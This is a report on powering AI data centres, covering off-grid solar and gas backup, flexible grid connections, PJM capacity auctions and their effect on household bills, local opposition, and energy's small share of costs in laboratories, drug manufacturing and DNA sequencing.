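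A 95% reliable supply leaves the data centre without the equivalent of 18 days of power a year, which almost no operator would accept. To fill the gap, the owner could install gas turbines large enough to run the whole site. The turbines would rarely burn fuel, so most of their cost would be the purchase price. They would bring the total cost of power to roughly $130 per MWh, or 13 cents per kWh. At that price, a 1 GW data centre would cost about 4% more per year than at the American industrial price. The true figure could be higher, because Dardour and colleagues used a single year's weather for each site, and that year may have been unusually favourable. They also describe their American results as what is possible at good locations, not what a typical project would pay.

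Costs elsewhere are lower. Among 252 Chinese solar farms in the study, the cheapest could supply 99% reliable power for $46 per MWh. The think tank Ember is also more optimistic about Las Vegas than Dardour and colleagues. It estimates that solar and batteries could meet 98% of demand there for $104 per MWh, or 60% for $65, according to Volts' *Solar+storage is so much farther along*. The difference probably comes from assumptions about equipment and loan costs.

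### Why there are so few off-grid solar sites

In December 2024 researchers at the payments company Stripe and two energy firms, Paces and Scale Microgrids, made a case for using solar this way, based on modelling thousands of combinations of panels, batteries and gas generators for data centres that train AI. pv magazine USA's *Off-grid solar-plus-storage could power data centers used for training AI models* (2024) reports that a system that got 44% of its energy from solar would cost about the same as one that ran only on gas. A 90% solar system would cost more, but less than power from the restarted reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The researchers found enough suitable land in the American Southwest for 1,200 GW of data centres. Nearly all of that land is privately owned, which makes approval simpler.

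In North American Clean Energy, the same researchers estimate that 90% solar costs $23 per MWh more than gas. That is about $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, which they say is close to what large technology companies already pay for carbon offsets. They think a well-planned project could open in 12 to 18 months. Scale Microgrids develops such systems and would benefit if the idea caught on, but the later figures from Dardour and colleagues also suggest that the cost is affordable.

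The researchers give several reasons why companies have not built these sites. Lenders are wary of financing the first large project of any kind. Data centre designers are used to demanding power 99.999% of the time, or all but about five minutes a year, although it isn't clear that training needs such high reliability. A 90% solar system also still costs more than gas, even if the fuel savings protect its owner from a price shock.

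Even a 90% solar system also needs enough generators to run the whole data centre during a long spell of bad weather. The panels save most of the fuel, but the developer still has to get the generators, so solar doesn't fully avoid the wait for gas turbines. Diesel generators would avoid that wait, since data centres routinely buy them for emergencies. A site with diesel backup can also be far from any gas pipeline. But it would burn much more diesel than an ordinary data centre, so it might have trouble getting an air permit.

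At least one small off-grid site is working. The AI cloud company Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials built it in about four months, according to Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence*. Over seven months it was available 99.2% of the time. At that rate it would be down for 70 hours a year, more than ten times as long as the average American grid connection. Crusoe was still satisfied enough to expand the site from four modular data centres to 24. The project is good evidence that off-grid sites can be built quickly, but only weak evidence that they can be built at a large scale, because these modules are far smaller than the sites that train leading models.

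A data centre with no grid connection could lower its costs by using direct current throughout. Solar panels produce direct current, and batteries and computers run on it, while the grid and most buildings use alternating current. Vernon notes in *How to Make Off Grid Data Centers Affordable* that the worst data centres convert between the two five or six times, losing energy and paying for equipment at each step. The IEA reports that AI data centres are moving towards high-voltage direct current anyway, because their racks need so much power.

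Solar could supply several gigawatts of off-grid data centres before 2030 if a large company went first. The panels and batteries are available, and Dardour and colleagues say that such systems usually take one or two years to build once they have permits. But no project of that size was running in the United States by late 2026, and companies in a hurry have mostly chosen gas.

### Using the grid's spare hours

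A data centre can run as a flexible load, which means its operator agrees to cut power use when the grid is strained. It needs no new power plant, because existing plants and lines can supply it outside the few hours of highest demand.

Suppose a grid can supply at most 100 GW. Demand reaches 100 GW for ten hours a year and 95 GW for another 24, and otherwise stays at or below 90. A group of data centres that draws a constant 10 GW wants to connect. In the ten worst hours it has to shut down completely, and in the next 24 it has to cut its use by half:

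energy given up = (10 GW × 10 hours) + (5 GW × 24 hours) = 220 GWh

The data centres would otherwise use 87,600 GWh a year, so they give up about 0.25% of their electricity. In return, they can connect without any new power plants.

In February 2025 Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that the American grid could serve 76 GW of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25% of their yearly electricity, as Ostrovsky reports. Kaufman reports in *Here's How We Can Power the AI Boom* that giving up 0.5% would make room for nearly 100 GW, and that cuts would last less than three hours on average. Doubling the share given up adds only about a third more room, because each additional gigawatt would exceed the grid's limit in more hours of the year.

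These figures are larger than the 45 GW that American AI data centres may need to add by 2030, but they are an upper limit. The spare capacity is scattered across the country, and a spare gigawatt in Oregon can't supply a data centre in Virginia. Spare capacity at power plants also doesn't help if the local substation or transmission line is full. Every new user would have to be flexible, including factories that might find it harder than data centres do. Norris told Kaufman that the country will still need more capacity and that flexibility can "buy us some time". The estimate is also based on past demand, and electric heating or a hotter climate could add peak hours.

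The cost to a data centre looks small. If a 1 GW site earns $10 billion a year, cutting its computing by 0.25% would lose it about $25 million, while a six-month wait with idle chips would cost nearly $4 billion. The site could avoid even the $25 million loss by running its own generators or batteries during the peak. The IEA expects data centres worldwide to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030, which they need anyway to smooth sudden changes in power use.

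Ostrovsky points out that if flexibility were easy, data centres would already be using it. In July 2026, he described the technical proposals as being at an early stage. Data centres often promise their customers near-constant service. Grid operators also need to be certain that a data centre will cut its power use when told to, because a failure to do so on the hottest day of the year could cause a blackout. The worst hours for the grid often cluster during a heatwave or cold snap, so a site with only four hours of battery storage may run out.

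Field trials have been small. Varun Sivaram, whom Kaufman quotes as an enthusiast for the Duke study, founded the start-up Emerald AI to make software for this purpose. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, Arizona, the company cut the power use of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours during peak demand, while keeping the most urgent work running. The trial is evidence that software can choose which jobs to slow down, but the chips drew less than a megawatt. In a gigawatt training run, all the chips work on the same calculation, so there are no lower-priority jobs to delay and the whole run would have to slow down or pause.

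Rules matter at least as much as software, because a data centre has no reason to be flexible unless the grid operator connects it sooner in return. The IEA recommends connections on these terms, known as non-firm connections. FERC's orders of June 2026 push regional grid operators to offer temporary service while utilities build upgrades, though the commission's rejection of most of PJM's curtailment plan in October shows how hard the terms are to write. Flexible load could make room for more data centres before 2030 than any other approach in this section, but most of that room depends on agreements that companies and utilities have not yet signed.

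### Training across distant sites

A developer that can't get 10 GW in one place may be able to get 1 GW at each of ten sites and link them by fibre-optic cable, but keeping the sites synchronised is difficult.

In the simplest method, every site holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the training data. After each step, the sites pool the corrections that they want to make to the model's parameters, so that all the copies stay identical. The amount of data is roughly:

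data sent by each site per step ≈ 2 × number of parameters × bytes per parameter

The factor of two arises because each site has to pass on its own corrections and then the combined result. For a model with 10 trillion parameters at two bytes each, this comes to 40 terabytes. If a step takes a minute and the sites exchange data throughout, each needs a connection of about 5.3 terabits per second. That is thousands of times faster than a good home connection, but a single pair of modern long-distance fibres can carry it. Distance adds little delay, since light in a fibre covers 4,000 kilometres in about 20 milliseconds, a tiny part of a one-minute step.

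If a training step took only six seconds, each site would need ten times the bandwidth. The sites would also have to wait for the slowest one, so a power cut or a broken cable at one site could delay all ten. Developers can reduce the traffic by compressing the corrections or exchanging them less often, but this may make the training less effective. A single large site avoids these problems, so developers have a good reason to fill the largest sites they can power before spreading a training run across the country.

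Splitting a training run across data centres lets a developer use spare power in many places, though it adds no electricity to the total supply. It combines well with flexible load, because regions rarely all reach peak demand in the same hour. It does little for inference, which companies already spread across many data centres.

### Nuclear, geothermal and orbital power

Technology companies have signed many deals for nuclear power, but few of these deals will add supply this decade. Buying the output of a running reactor gives a data centre reliable power but leaves less for other grid users. Restarting a closed reactor does add supply. Microsoft has agreed to buy power from Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor, which closed in 2019 and has a capacity of about 0.8 GW. Few other closed plants are in good enough condition to reopen, so restarts might add 2 or 3 GW in total.

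Conditional agreements for small modular reactors grew from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW by the spring of 2026, according to the IEA. They commit the buyer only if the developer meets certain terms. These agreements help a reactor company raise money, but a data centre can't rely on them in its plans for 2028. No American company had a small modular reactor in commercial operation when the IEA published the 45 GW figure, and the first units of a new design usually take longer and cost more than planned.

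Geothermal plants are quicker to build than reactors, and the new drilling methods are getting cheaper, but geothermal power is starting from a very small base. In December 2025, Pandey and colleagues expected neither nuclear nor geothermal to add much generation for about three years. Geothermal could matter regionally by 2030, especially in the western United States, and both could be important in the 2030s.

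Some companies want to put data centres in orbit, where solar panels can get sunlight almost all the time and need little energy storage. At 22% efficiency, about 3.3 square kilometres of panels would produce 1 GW. Cooling is harder than on Earth because a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. A surface at 60°C radiates about 700 watts per square metre, so 1 GW of waste heat would require at least 0.7 square kilometres of radiators that emit from both sides. Rockets would have to carry the panels, radiators and chips into orbit, where they would be hard to repair. In November 2025 Google announced plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. Reaching gigawatts by 2030 would require launch costs to fall and launch rates to rise very quickly, so orbital data centres are unlikely to relieve the present shortage.

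### What could be ready by 2030

The IEA forecasts 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas, which is between a third and three-fifths of the 45 GW that American AI data centres may need to add by 2030. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because some of that gas capacity will be in other countries or serve ordinary data centres. If restarted reactors and off-grid solar supplied another 5 GW in total, the grid would still have to provide at least 13 GW and perhaps 25, or 3 to 6 GW a year over four years. Flexible connections could provide this without new power plants if a third of the 76 GW in the Duke estimate proved usable.

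The larger forecasts would be much harder to meet. Ostrovsky writes that American AI data centres could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if recent trends continue, which is 85 GW more than the country probably had at the end of 2025. Even the top of the IEA's range for on-site gas would cover less than a third of that increase, and the grid would have to connect more than 50 GW in four years.

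## Electricity bills, local opposition and who pays

Public opposition may block data centres even where companies can build or connect enough power. Gallup found that 71% of Americans oppose an AI data centre near them, according to Particle.news' *AI Data Centers Face National Pushback as New Study Flags Power-Price Risks*. In a YouGov poll reported by Fortune (2026), more than two-thirds expected a local data centre to raise electricity prices. Studies disagree on whether it would.

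### How a data centre changes other people's bills

A utility has fixed costs, mainly for power plants and lines, and variable costs, mainly for fuel. Its average price has to cover both:

average price = (fixed costs ÷ electricity sold) + variable cost per kWh

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year, sells 10 TWh a year and spends 5 cents per kWh on fuel. Its average price is 15 cents per kWh. A data centre then starts buying 2.5 TWh a year. If the utility can serve it with existing equipment, the average price falls to 13 cents, because the same fixed costs are spread over more sales. If the utility has to add plants and lines that cost $400 million a year, the average price rises to 16.2 cents. The price stays at 15 cents if the additions cost $250 million a year, or 10 cents for each new kWh, which is what existing customers were already paying towards fixed costs.

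Fuel may also get more expensive, because extra demand brings costlier plants into use, and in a wholesale market the last plant needed usually sets the price paid to all of them.

Household bills depend on how regulators divide costs among groups of customers, so the average price doesn't determine them. Regulators often charge each group for its share of demand during the hour when total demand is highest (Fortune, 2026). A data centre that switches to its own generators for that hour can avoid much of the charge for power lines it uses all year.

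*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) models the effect of such rules. Data centre growth adds 1.64 cents per kWh to household costs in the model, or about $170 a year for an average American home. If data centres avoid the peak charge entirely, the increase is 1.87 cents, although the grid costs no more to build. Higher wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase and transmission charges for the other 32%, so household bills could rise even if data centres paid for every new line.

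### PJM's capacity auctions

The argument over bills is fiercest in the territory of PJM, which serves 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM pays power plants to be available at times of greatest need, in addition to paying for the electricity they produce. It sets the price in a capacity auction, which works roughly like this:

1. PJM forecasts peak demand for a future year and adds a reserve, currently 20%, chosen so that supply should fall short only about once in ten years.
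2. Owners of power plants offer their effective capacity, not their nameplate capacity, at a price per megawatt per day.
3. PJM accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough capacity, and pays all the accepted plants the same price.
4. Utilities and other electricity suppliers pay the bill and pass it on to their customers.

Because every plant gets the same price, a small shortage can be very expensive. If PJM buys 130,000 megawatts at $100 per megawatt-day, it pays $4.7 billion for the year. If it needs another 5,000 megawatts, about 4% more, and has to pay $300 to get them, the total triples to $14.8 billion.

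Something similar happened in the real auctions, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026):

| Year of supply | Price per megawatt-day | Total cost | Reserve obtained | Target reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | $34.13 | $2.2 billion | 20.3% | 14.9% |
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% | 17.7% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% | 18.6% |
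| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% | 20.0% |

The last three prices are caps that PJM agreed with the governors of its states. In the most recent auction, in July 2026, PJM fell 6,831 megawatts short of its requirement. It says it may still be able to serve everyone in 2028, but with smaller reserves and more risk.

PJM also simulated the July auction without the cap. The price would have been $554.72 in most of the region and the total cost $13.3 billion higher, but PJM would have obtained only 77 more megawatts. If plant owners would have made the same offers without the cap, it saved customers a lot of money and gave up almost no capacity for that year. The cap could still reduce supply in later years, because high prices are supposed to persuade investors to build. PJM acknowledges in its auction report that a cap can reduce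 investment and therefore supply. Only 525 megawatts of new plants and upgrades won contracts in July. PJM set the cap for four auctions, and July's was the third.

Higher prices might not bring many new power plants either. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) argues that investors are also holding back because they don't know how many data centres will open or how PJM will change its rules. Gas turbines are scarce at any price PJM is likely to pay.

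### How much of the increase data centres caused

Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, estimates data centres' effect by comparing each auction's cost with what it would have been without their added demand. On this estimate, data centres account for $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the $63.6 billion cost of the last four auctions, Utility Dive reports. They accounted for $6.5 billion in the December 2025 auction, including $6.2 billion from sites not yet built. Households may therefore pay to reserve power for data centres that never open.

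Brent Nelson of the consultancy Ascend Analytics disputes this reading in *Why Blocking New Data Centers May Not Fix PJM's Price Crisis*. He argues that data centres only brought the price increase forward, and that demand growth from other causes would eventually have raised prices just as much, because the capacity price reflects the cost of bringing new plants to market. The monitor considers it misleading to blame the increase on a general tightening of supply and demand.

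Part of the disagreement is about what it means to cause a price rise. In the example above, the last 5,000 megawatts of demand add $10 billion, and removing any 5,000 megawatts would save that amount, whether the demand came from data centres, factories or air conditioners. If each group's share of the cost is calculated this way, the shares can add up to more than 100%. PJM also began rating its plants' reliability by a new method in the auction where the price first jumped. But data centre demand is what has been growing, and PJM attributes the latest rise in its forecast largely to new large users. The monitor's figure is a reasonable explanation of why prices rose when they did, but it is a poor guide to what prices would be in 2035 without data centres.

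The 46% also applies only to capacity, a fairly small part of the bill. Penn State puts capacity at 13% of PJM's wholesale costs in 2026, so data centres' share of it would be about 6% of wholesale costs, not counting their effect on energy and transmission prices.

### Why the studies of bills disagree

The best-known evidence that growing demand can lower prices is from the Berkeley laboratory. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025) compares changes in average electricity prices across the 48 contiguous states between 2019 and 2024. It uses regression, a statistical method, to try to separate the effects of several causes, including rooftop solar, gas prices, renewable energy mandates and California's wildfires. When one state's electricity sales grew by 10% more than another's, its price tended to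 fall by 0.6 cents per kWh relative to the other's.

The researchers' explanation matches the first case in the utility example. Utilities spent heavily in those years on replacing old lines, which they would have had to do anyway, and states where demand was growing spread the cost over more sales. But the effect was smaller and not statistically significant for households, perhaps because regulators tended to favour large customers when they divided costs. The study measured growth in all demand rather than data centres alone, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the pattern will hold when demand grows quickly across the whole country.

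Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University reached a much less favourable result in *Nature Energy* in November 2026. Their study covers four large American grids over the years 2020 to 2025 and draws on records of roughly 4,000 data centres, some running and some only planned. Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026) reports their estimate that data centre growth required $8.25 billion of grid infrastructure in 2025. Data centres paid $3.12 billion of this, or 38%, and residents paid most of the rest. This is partly because regulators often divide costs by past consumption, and a data centre that hasn't opened has none. Residents of New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Ohio are helping to pay for upgrades that serve Virginia's data centres. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) adds that poorer and rural households bore a disproportionate share.

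Feng and You also found that data centres raised wholesale prices in 2025 by almost 20% in the southern Bay Area, nearly 17% around Dallas and 15% in Virginia. They found no clear change in New York, which has fewer data centres.

These results can be consistent with the Berkeley laboratory's, because the two studies cover different years, prices and customers. PJM's high capacity prices took effect in June 2025, after the Berkeley data end. A 15% rise in the wholesale price also raises the bill by less than 15%, because the bill includes the cost of local lines. Utilities usually recover the cost of a new line over decades, so most of the $8.25 billion has not yet appeared on bills.

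Other studies of retail prices find small effects so far. Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt of the University of Southern California found that when a utility's data centre capacity doubles, household prices rise by 0.62%, or less than $1 a month. The effect appeared mainly at cooperatives and city-owned utilities, according to Bot Mutiny. A working paper from EPRI found that data centres lowered retail prices between 2015 and 2024, Fortune reports. Researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania concluded that the effect on household prices is probably small, according to Slashdot's *Do Data Centers Have a Smaller Effect on Electricity Prices* (2026). Tuvel's *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey's Electric Bills?* (2026) answers "mostly not yet" for the state, which is in PJM.

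Some differences remain unexplained. Another model of wholesale markets showed little effect in most of California, which is hard to reconcile with Feng and You's estimate of 20% for the southern Bay Area.

The effect will probably grow before it shrinks. In the theoretical model in *On the predictability of the effects of data centers electricity demand shocks* (Crampes and Estache, 2026), existing customers generally lose in the short run and recover later, as one would expect if demand arrives faster than new plants. A study in *Environmental Research Letters* projects that data centres will raise American wholesale electricity prices by 6% to 29% by 2030. The study's highest regional figure is 57%, according to TechRadar's *Get ready for more bill rises*.

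### Votes, tariffs and pledges

Household electricity prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025, according to the literature review *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, which lists storm repairs, fuel prices and work to strengthen the grid among the causes. Customers can't tell from the total on their bills how much each cause added, so they may be blaming data centres for increases that had other causes.

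On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, and only one town sided with the industry, according to press counts in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The measures ranged from bans and caps on megawatts to votes on the zoning of particular sites and purely advisory questions, according to Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Voters' complaints included utility costs and pollution, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026), and land use and local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). The near-unanimous result probably overstates how often towns would reject data centres, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised.

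State governments can do more than towns to slow construction. The credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS warned in July that states were considering new taxes, restrictions and moratoriums, Utility Dive reports. Texas has gone furthest among the largest markets; its governor paused new connections in August. Canary Media's *Voters gave a big middle finger to data centers* (2026) reports that Democrats who had campaigned on reining in data centres swept races for Congress and governor in November, so more states may act.

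Many regulators would rather change who pays. Utilities normally charge each group of customers the average cost of serving that group. Under the new large-load tariffs, a data centre signs a long contract with strict billing terms and pays for the equipment built to serve it. Dominion Energy, which serves more American data centres than any other utility, admits that such tariffs can't remove all the risk of a customer leaving (World Economic Forum, 2025). Suppose a utility builds a $400 million line for a data centre, recovers the cost evenly over 40 years and has a 15-year contract with the data centre. If the data centre closes when the contract ends and nobody replaces it, other customers have to cover the remaining $250 million, before interest.

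Google, Meta, Microsoft and others promised at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from price rises that their data centres cause. In July the government extended this voluntary pledge to utilities and governors, and it says the pledge now covers 80% of the electricity delivered to American homes and businesses, HEC Paris reports. According to NPR's *AI data centers* (2026), the House of Representatives passed a Ratepayer Protection Act in September that would only have states consider making large users pay, and by October the Senate's Democratic leader opposed it.

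Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that companies can't keep the pledge under PJM's current rules. They can pay for their own lines, but their demand still raises the single capacity price that everyone pays. He wants data centres to contract for their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction with 15-year contracts.

Technology companies could afford to pay for the infrastructure their data centres need, or to buy capacity at a higher price in a separate auction. Electricity is a small part of what AI costs, and the $5.13 billion that others paid towards data centres' infrastructure in 2025 is little more than 1% of what five large technology companies invested that year. At PJM's capped price, a data centre that draws 1 GW pays about $119 million a year in capacity charges. If a separate auction tripled that price, the site's total yearly cost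 would rise by roughly 3%. Rules that make data centres pay these costs are unlikely to stop many from being built, and might remove one of the main reasons people oppose them.

### Cancelled or moved

Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 25 American data centre projects in 2025, four times as many as in 2024, according to thinc.blog's *Put Data Centers to Work* (2026). One was probably Google's large project in Indianapolis, which the company dropped amid a local backlash (Inside Climate News, *A New Unifying Issue*). The cancellations equal about 2% of the roughly 1,300 American data centres that Darbro counts in various stages of construction in January 2026.

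The number of projects is a poor measure of lost capacity, because a data centre can draw 10 megawatts or 1,000. If the 25 projects had averaged 200 megawatts, they would have totalled 5 gigawatts, a serious loss compared with the 12 gigawatts that developers planned to open in 2026. But opposition has probably removed much less capacity permanently than it has blocked, because some projects would have failed anyway for lack of power, equipment or customers, and a company that loses one site can often use another.

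Darbro reports that 67% of planned data centres are in rural areas and 39% are in areas that have none today. This is only weak evidence that protests are pushing developers out of cities, because cheap land and available power would draw them to rural areas anyway. Rural residents may not be more welcoming. In a survey by the University of Illinois and Purdue University, they worried more than others about electricity costs and farmland (Cross, 2026, *Data centers have moved into rural America. So have the concerns*).

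A developer refused by one town can build in another as long as enough towns accept. It needs to approach two towns on average to get one site if half of all towns refuse, and ten if 90% refuse, and each attempt can take months. The United States has tens of thousands of local governments, so refusals by a few dozen leave developers many other places to try, though far fewer places also have a strong grid connection or a gas pipeline nearby.

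Moving a data centre within the same grid also does not lower most electricity bills. PJM's capacity price in July was the same throughout its territory, so a data centre that moves from Virginia to Ohio spares its Virginia neighbours the noise but still adds to the capacity costs of households in New Jersey. Anger about bills could therefore persist wherever in the region data centres are built, and it is more likely than anger about a particular site to lead to state-wide rules.

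Some projects may leave a country. OpenAI has paused Stargate UK, its planned data centre in north-east England, partly because of energy costs, according to Electric Insights' *Britain’s AI ambitions depend on the grid*. Britain approved nearly £10 billion of data centres in 2025, but companies built less than £1 billion. Construction takes time, so the gap doesn't mean the approved projects have failed, but approval doesn't guarantee that they will be built.

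So far, opposition has mostly delayed American data centres or moved them elsewhere rather than reduced their total. Microsoft was still adding a gigawatt a quarter in mid-2026, after the cancellations of 2025. The November votes are too recent to show up in construction figures. Opposition would become a real limit if several large states closed their grids to data centres at once, because few other places could connect tens of gigawatts by 2030.

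Companies could still try to buy local consent. Thinc.blog describes research by the Centre for Net Zero, part of the British energy company Octopus, on requiring data centres to lower their neighbours' bills as a condition of building. A 1 GW site that earns $10 billion a year could pay 100,000 nearby households $1,000 each with 1% of its revenue. That might win over people who mainly object to the bills, but probably not those who object to losing farmland or living beside gas turbines.

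## Energy in biological research and medicines

Medicine makers need far less electricity than AI companies do. American drug factories bought 13.4 TWh in 2022, according to the EIA, slightly less than two of the 1 GW data centres in Epoch AI's cost model would use in a year. This figure includes ordinary pills as well as drugs made by living cells. The industry's growth is therefore unlikely to cause a national power shortage. Energy prices could still limit that growth if energy made up a large share of the cost of laboratory work and medicines.

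### Where laboratories use energy

A research laboratory uses at least five to ten times as much energy as an office building of the same size, according to *The relevance of sustainable laboratory practices*. Ventilation is the largest use. A laboratory has to remove fumes, so its fans move two to ten times as much air as an office's, and the building has to heat or cool the replacement air.

Much of that air leaves through fume hoods, the glass-fronted cabinets in which researchers handle hazardous chemicals. One hood can use up to 35 megawatt-hours a year, as much as three average American homes, according to *From grassroots to strategy*, a study of Utrecht University in the Netherlands. The university ran 705 hoods in 2024. Newer systems save energy by reducing the airflow when nobody is using the hood. American laboratories have between 500,000 and 1.5 million hoods and spend more than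 $6 billion a year running them, or $4,000 to $12,000 each.

Laboratories also keep cells and tissue in freezers at −80°C. Each freezer typically uses about 6 megawatt-hours of electricity a year, with a range of 3 to 13.6. Raising the temperature to −70°C cuts electricity use by 36% without harming the samples, according to *(Un)Sustainable Science*. At 15 cents per kWh, this would save about $320 a year per freezer.

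These are large amounts of energy for single pieces of equipment, but their cost is small next to salaries. If ten researchers share four fume hoods and three of these freezers, the equipment would use at most 158 megawatt-hours a year, which costs about $24,000 at 15 cents per kWh. If each researcher costs $100,000 a year, doubling the price of electricity would cost the laboratory about a quarter of one researcher's pay.

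### Clean rooms, water and steam

A drug plant uses much of its energy to keep dust and microbes out of the product in clean rooms, where fans constantly replace the air with filtered air. Plants grade these rooms by cleanliness. *Evaluating Ecological Impact and Sustainability in the Manufacturing of Advanced Therapies*, a study of treatments made from living cells, uses 55 air changes an hour for grade B, 35 for grade C and 15 for grade D.

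A 100-square-metre grade B room with a 3-metre ceiling holds 300 cubic metres of air, so its fans have to move 16,500 cubic metres an hour. If all of that air came from outdoors, warming it by 10°C would take about 55 kilowatts around the clock. Manufacturers can avoid much of this heating by filtering and reusing indoor air. They can also handle the cells in sealed equipment, which may allow a lower grade of room. Moving from grade B to grade D reduces the airflow by 73%.

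Ventilation accounts for most of the electricity used to make drug ingredients, according to *Closing Data Gaps for LCA of Pharmaceutical Production*, which estimates factories' energy use by scaling up laboratory data. Heat use, by contrast, rises with the complexity of the chemistry, because each extra step brings more purification and more solvent to recover.

The same applies to antibodies, the proteins that doctors use against many cancers and immune diseases. In *Life‐cycle and cost of goods assessment of fed‐batch and perfusion‐based manufacturing processes*, the researchers calculated a plant's ventilation energy from the floor area of each grade of room. The amount of antibody doesn't enter into that calculation, so:

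ventilation energy per gram = yearly ventilation energy ÷ grams made per year

If the cells produce twice as much antibody in the same rooms, the ventilation energy per gram halves. But a half-empty plant uses nearly as much energy for ventilation as a full one.

Drug factories also need steam to sterilise their tanks and very pure water for injectable drugs. Boiling away a litre of water takes about 0.72 kWh, although stills that reuse the heat need much less. Drug makers therefore depend on fuel as well as electricity. Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that makes insulin and the weight-loss drug Wegovy, used 1,726 GWh of energy in 2025. It got 40% of this from burning fuel, mostly natural gas, petroleum products, and biogas or other renewable fuels. It bought nearly all the rest as electricity, heat, steam or cooling.

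### Energy's share of the price of medicines

American drug makers spent $1,249 million on electricity, $508 million on natural gas and $21 million on steam in 2022, a total of $1.78 billion, according to the EIA's *Expenditures for purchased electricity, natural gas, and steam, 2022* (2025). That was 0.9% of the value of the industry's output that year, which was $203.2 billion according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Sectoral Output for Manufacturing*.

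That output figure leaves out sales from one drug maker to another. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Manufacturers' Value of Shipments* gives a broader measure that is about 30% higher at recent rates, which would lower energy's share to around 0.7%. Drug makers spent $55.8 billion on energy, materials and services from other industries in 2022, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Intermediate Inputs Costs for Manufacturing*, and energy was 3% of that.

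For each dollar of sales, drug makers use about a fifth as much energy as American manufacturers on average, though makers of machinery and cars use even less. The figures below are from the EIA's *Consumption ratios of fuel, 2022* (2026), converted into kilowatt-hours, and include both fuel and electricity.

| American industry, 2022 | Energy per dollar of sales | Sales per kWh of energy |
|---|---|---|
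| Medicines | 0.15 kWh | $6.80 |
| Computer chips and related devices | 0.38 kWh | $2.60 |
| All manufacturing | 0.70 kWh | $1.40 |
| Fuel ethanol | 2.7 kWh | $0.37 |
| Cement | 10 kWh | $0.10 |

Some drug companies earn much more per kWh than the average. Novo Nordisk's sales in 2025 were $46.7 billion, according to its *Financial report for the period 1 January 2025 to 31 December 2025* (2026). It used 1,726 GWh of energy, so its sales were $27 per kWh, more than twenty times the $1.20 calculated from OpenAI's published figures. At an average of 10 cents per kWh, that energy would cost $173 million, or 0.4% of sales. Doubling the price would reduce the company's operating profit of $19.3 billion by less than 1%.

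The $27 per kWh is high partly because Novo Nordisk's prices also cover research and failed drugs. A company making cheap, unpatented medicines would earn much less per kWh. The figure also leaves out the energy that suppliers use. Novo Nordisk's own operations produce about 11% of the greenhouse gas emissions it reports, when emissions from purchased energy are calculated using local grid averages. If energy use were split in the same proportion, the company would earn about $3 for each kWh used along the whole supply chain. This estimate is very rough because emissions are not closely proportional to energy use, but it suggests that even a general rise in energy prices would not make such medicines unprofitable.

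Energy makes up a larger share of the cost of cell therapies, which manufacturers produce in small batches. *Enabling Mesenchymal Stromal Cells and Their Extracellular Vesicles Clinical Availability* models a plant where each batch would cost €531,000. Utilities make up 7.4% of this, compared with 47% for the facility, 24% for labour and 14% for laboratory testing and quality control. Doubling the cost of utilities would therefore add about 7% to the cost of a batch, about as much as doubling the price of electricity adds to the cost of an AI data centre. The model leaves out the costs of research and sales, so utilities would be a smaller share of the final price.

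### Power cuts

Drug makers and laboratories have more reason to worry about power cuts than about the price of power. A researcher can't restore a thawed tissue sample the way an AI developer can restart a training run from a saved copy. In the cell-therapy model, a power cut that ruined one batch would waste as much money as the plant spends on utilities for 13 batches.

Backup power is fairly easy to provide because the most sensitive equipment uses little power. Utrecht's veterinary faculty has 82 −80°C freezers, which each use 6 megawatt-hours a year and together draw 56 kilowatts on average. A modest diesel generator could supply that, with some spare capacity for starting the motors. A well-insulated freezer also stays cold for some hours after the power fails. Running a whole plant's clean rooms takes a bigger generator, and a clinic in a country with daily power cuts may have no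 generator for its vaccine refrigerators.

Novo Nordisk lists climate-related disruption of its operations and supply chain as a risk and checks its production sites for natural hazards every year. It also considers energy supply when it studies how a shift away from fossil fuels might affect the business. This suggests that a large drug maker takes the reliability of its supplies seriously, but it doesn't show how often power cuts have interrupted production.

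### Why reading DNA became cheap

The cost of sequencing, or reading DNA, has fallen among the fastest of any cost in any industry, and cheap energy contributed almost nothing to the fall. NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, has tracked the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome at the centres it funds. That cost fell from about $100 million in 2001 to $10 million in 2007 and $8,000 in 2013, according to *Historical Perspective, Development and Applications of Next-Generation Sequencing in Plant Virology*. In October 2026, the sequencing-machine maker Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a product that it says makes it possible to sequence a genome for $60.

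A manufacturer's advertised price may leave out some of the costs that NHGRI counts, which include labour, utilities and machines. But even if the true cost of sequencing a human genome were $100 today, it would have fallen a millionfold since 2001. American electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, hardly changed over the same period. Sequencing costs began their steepest fall in 2008, the year oil reached a record price.

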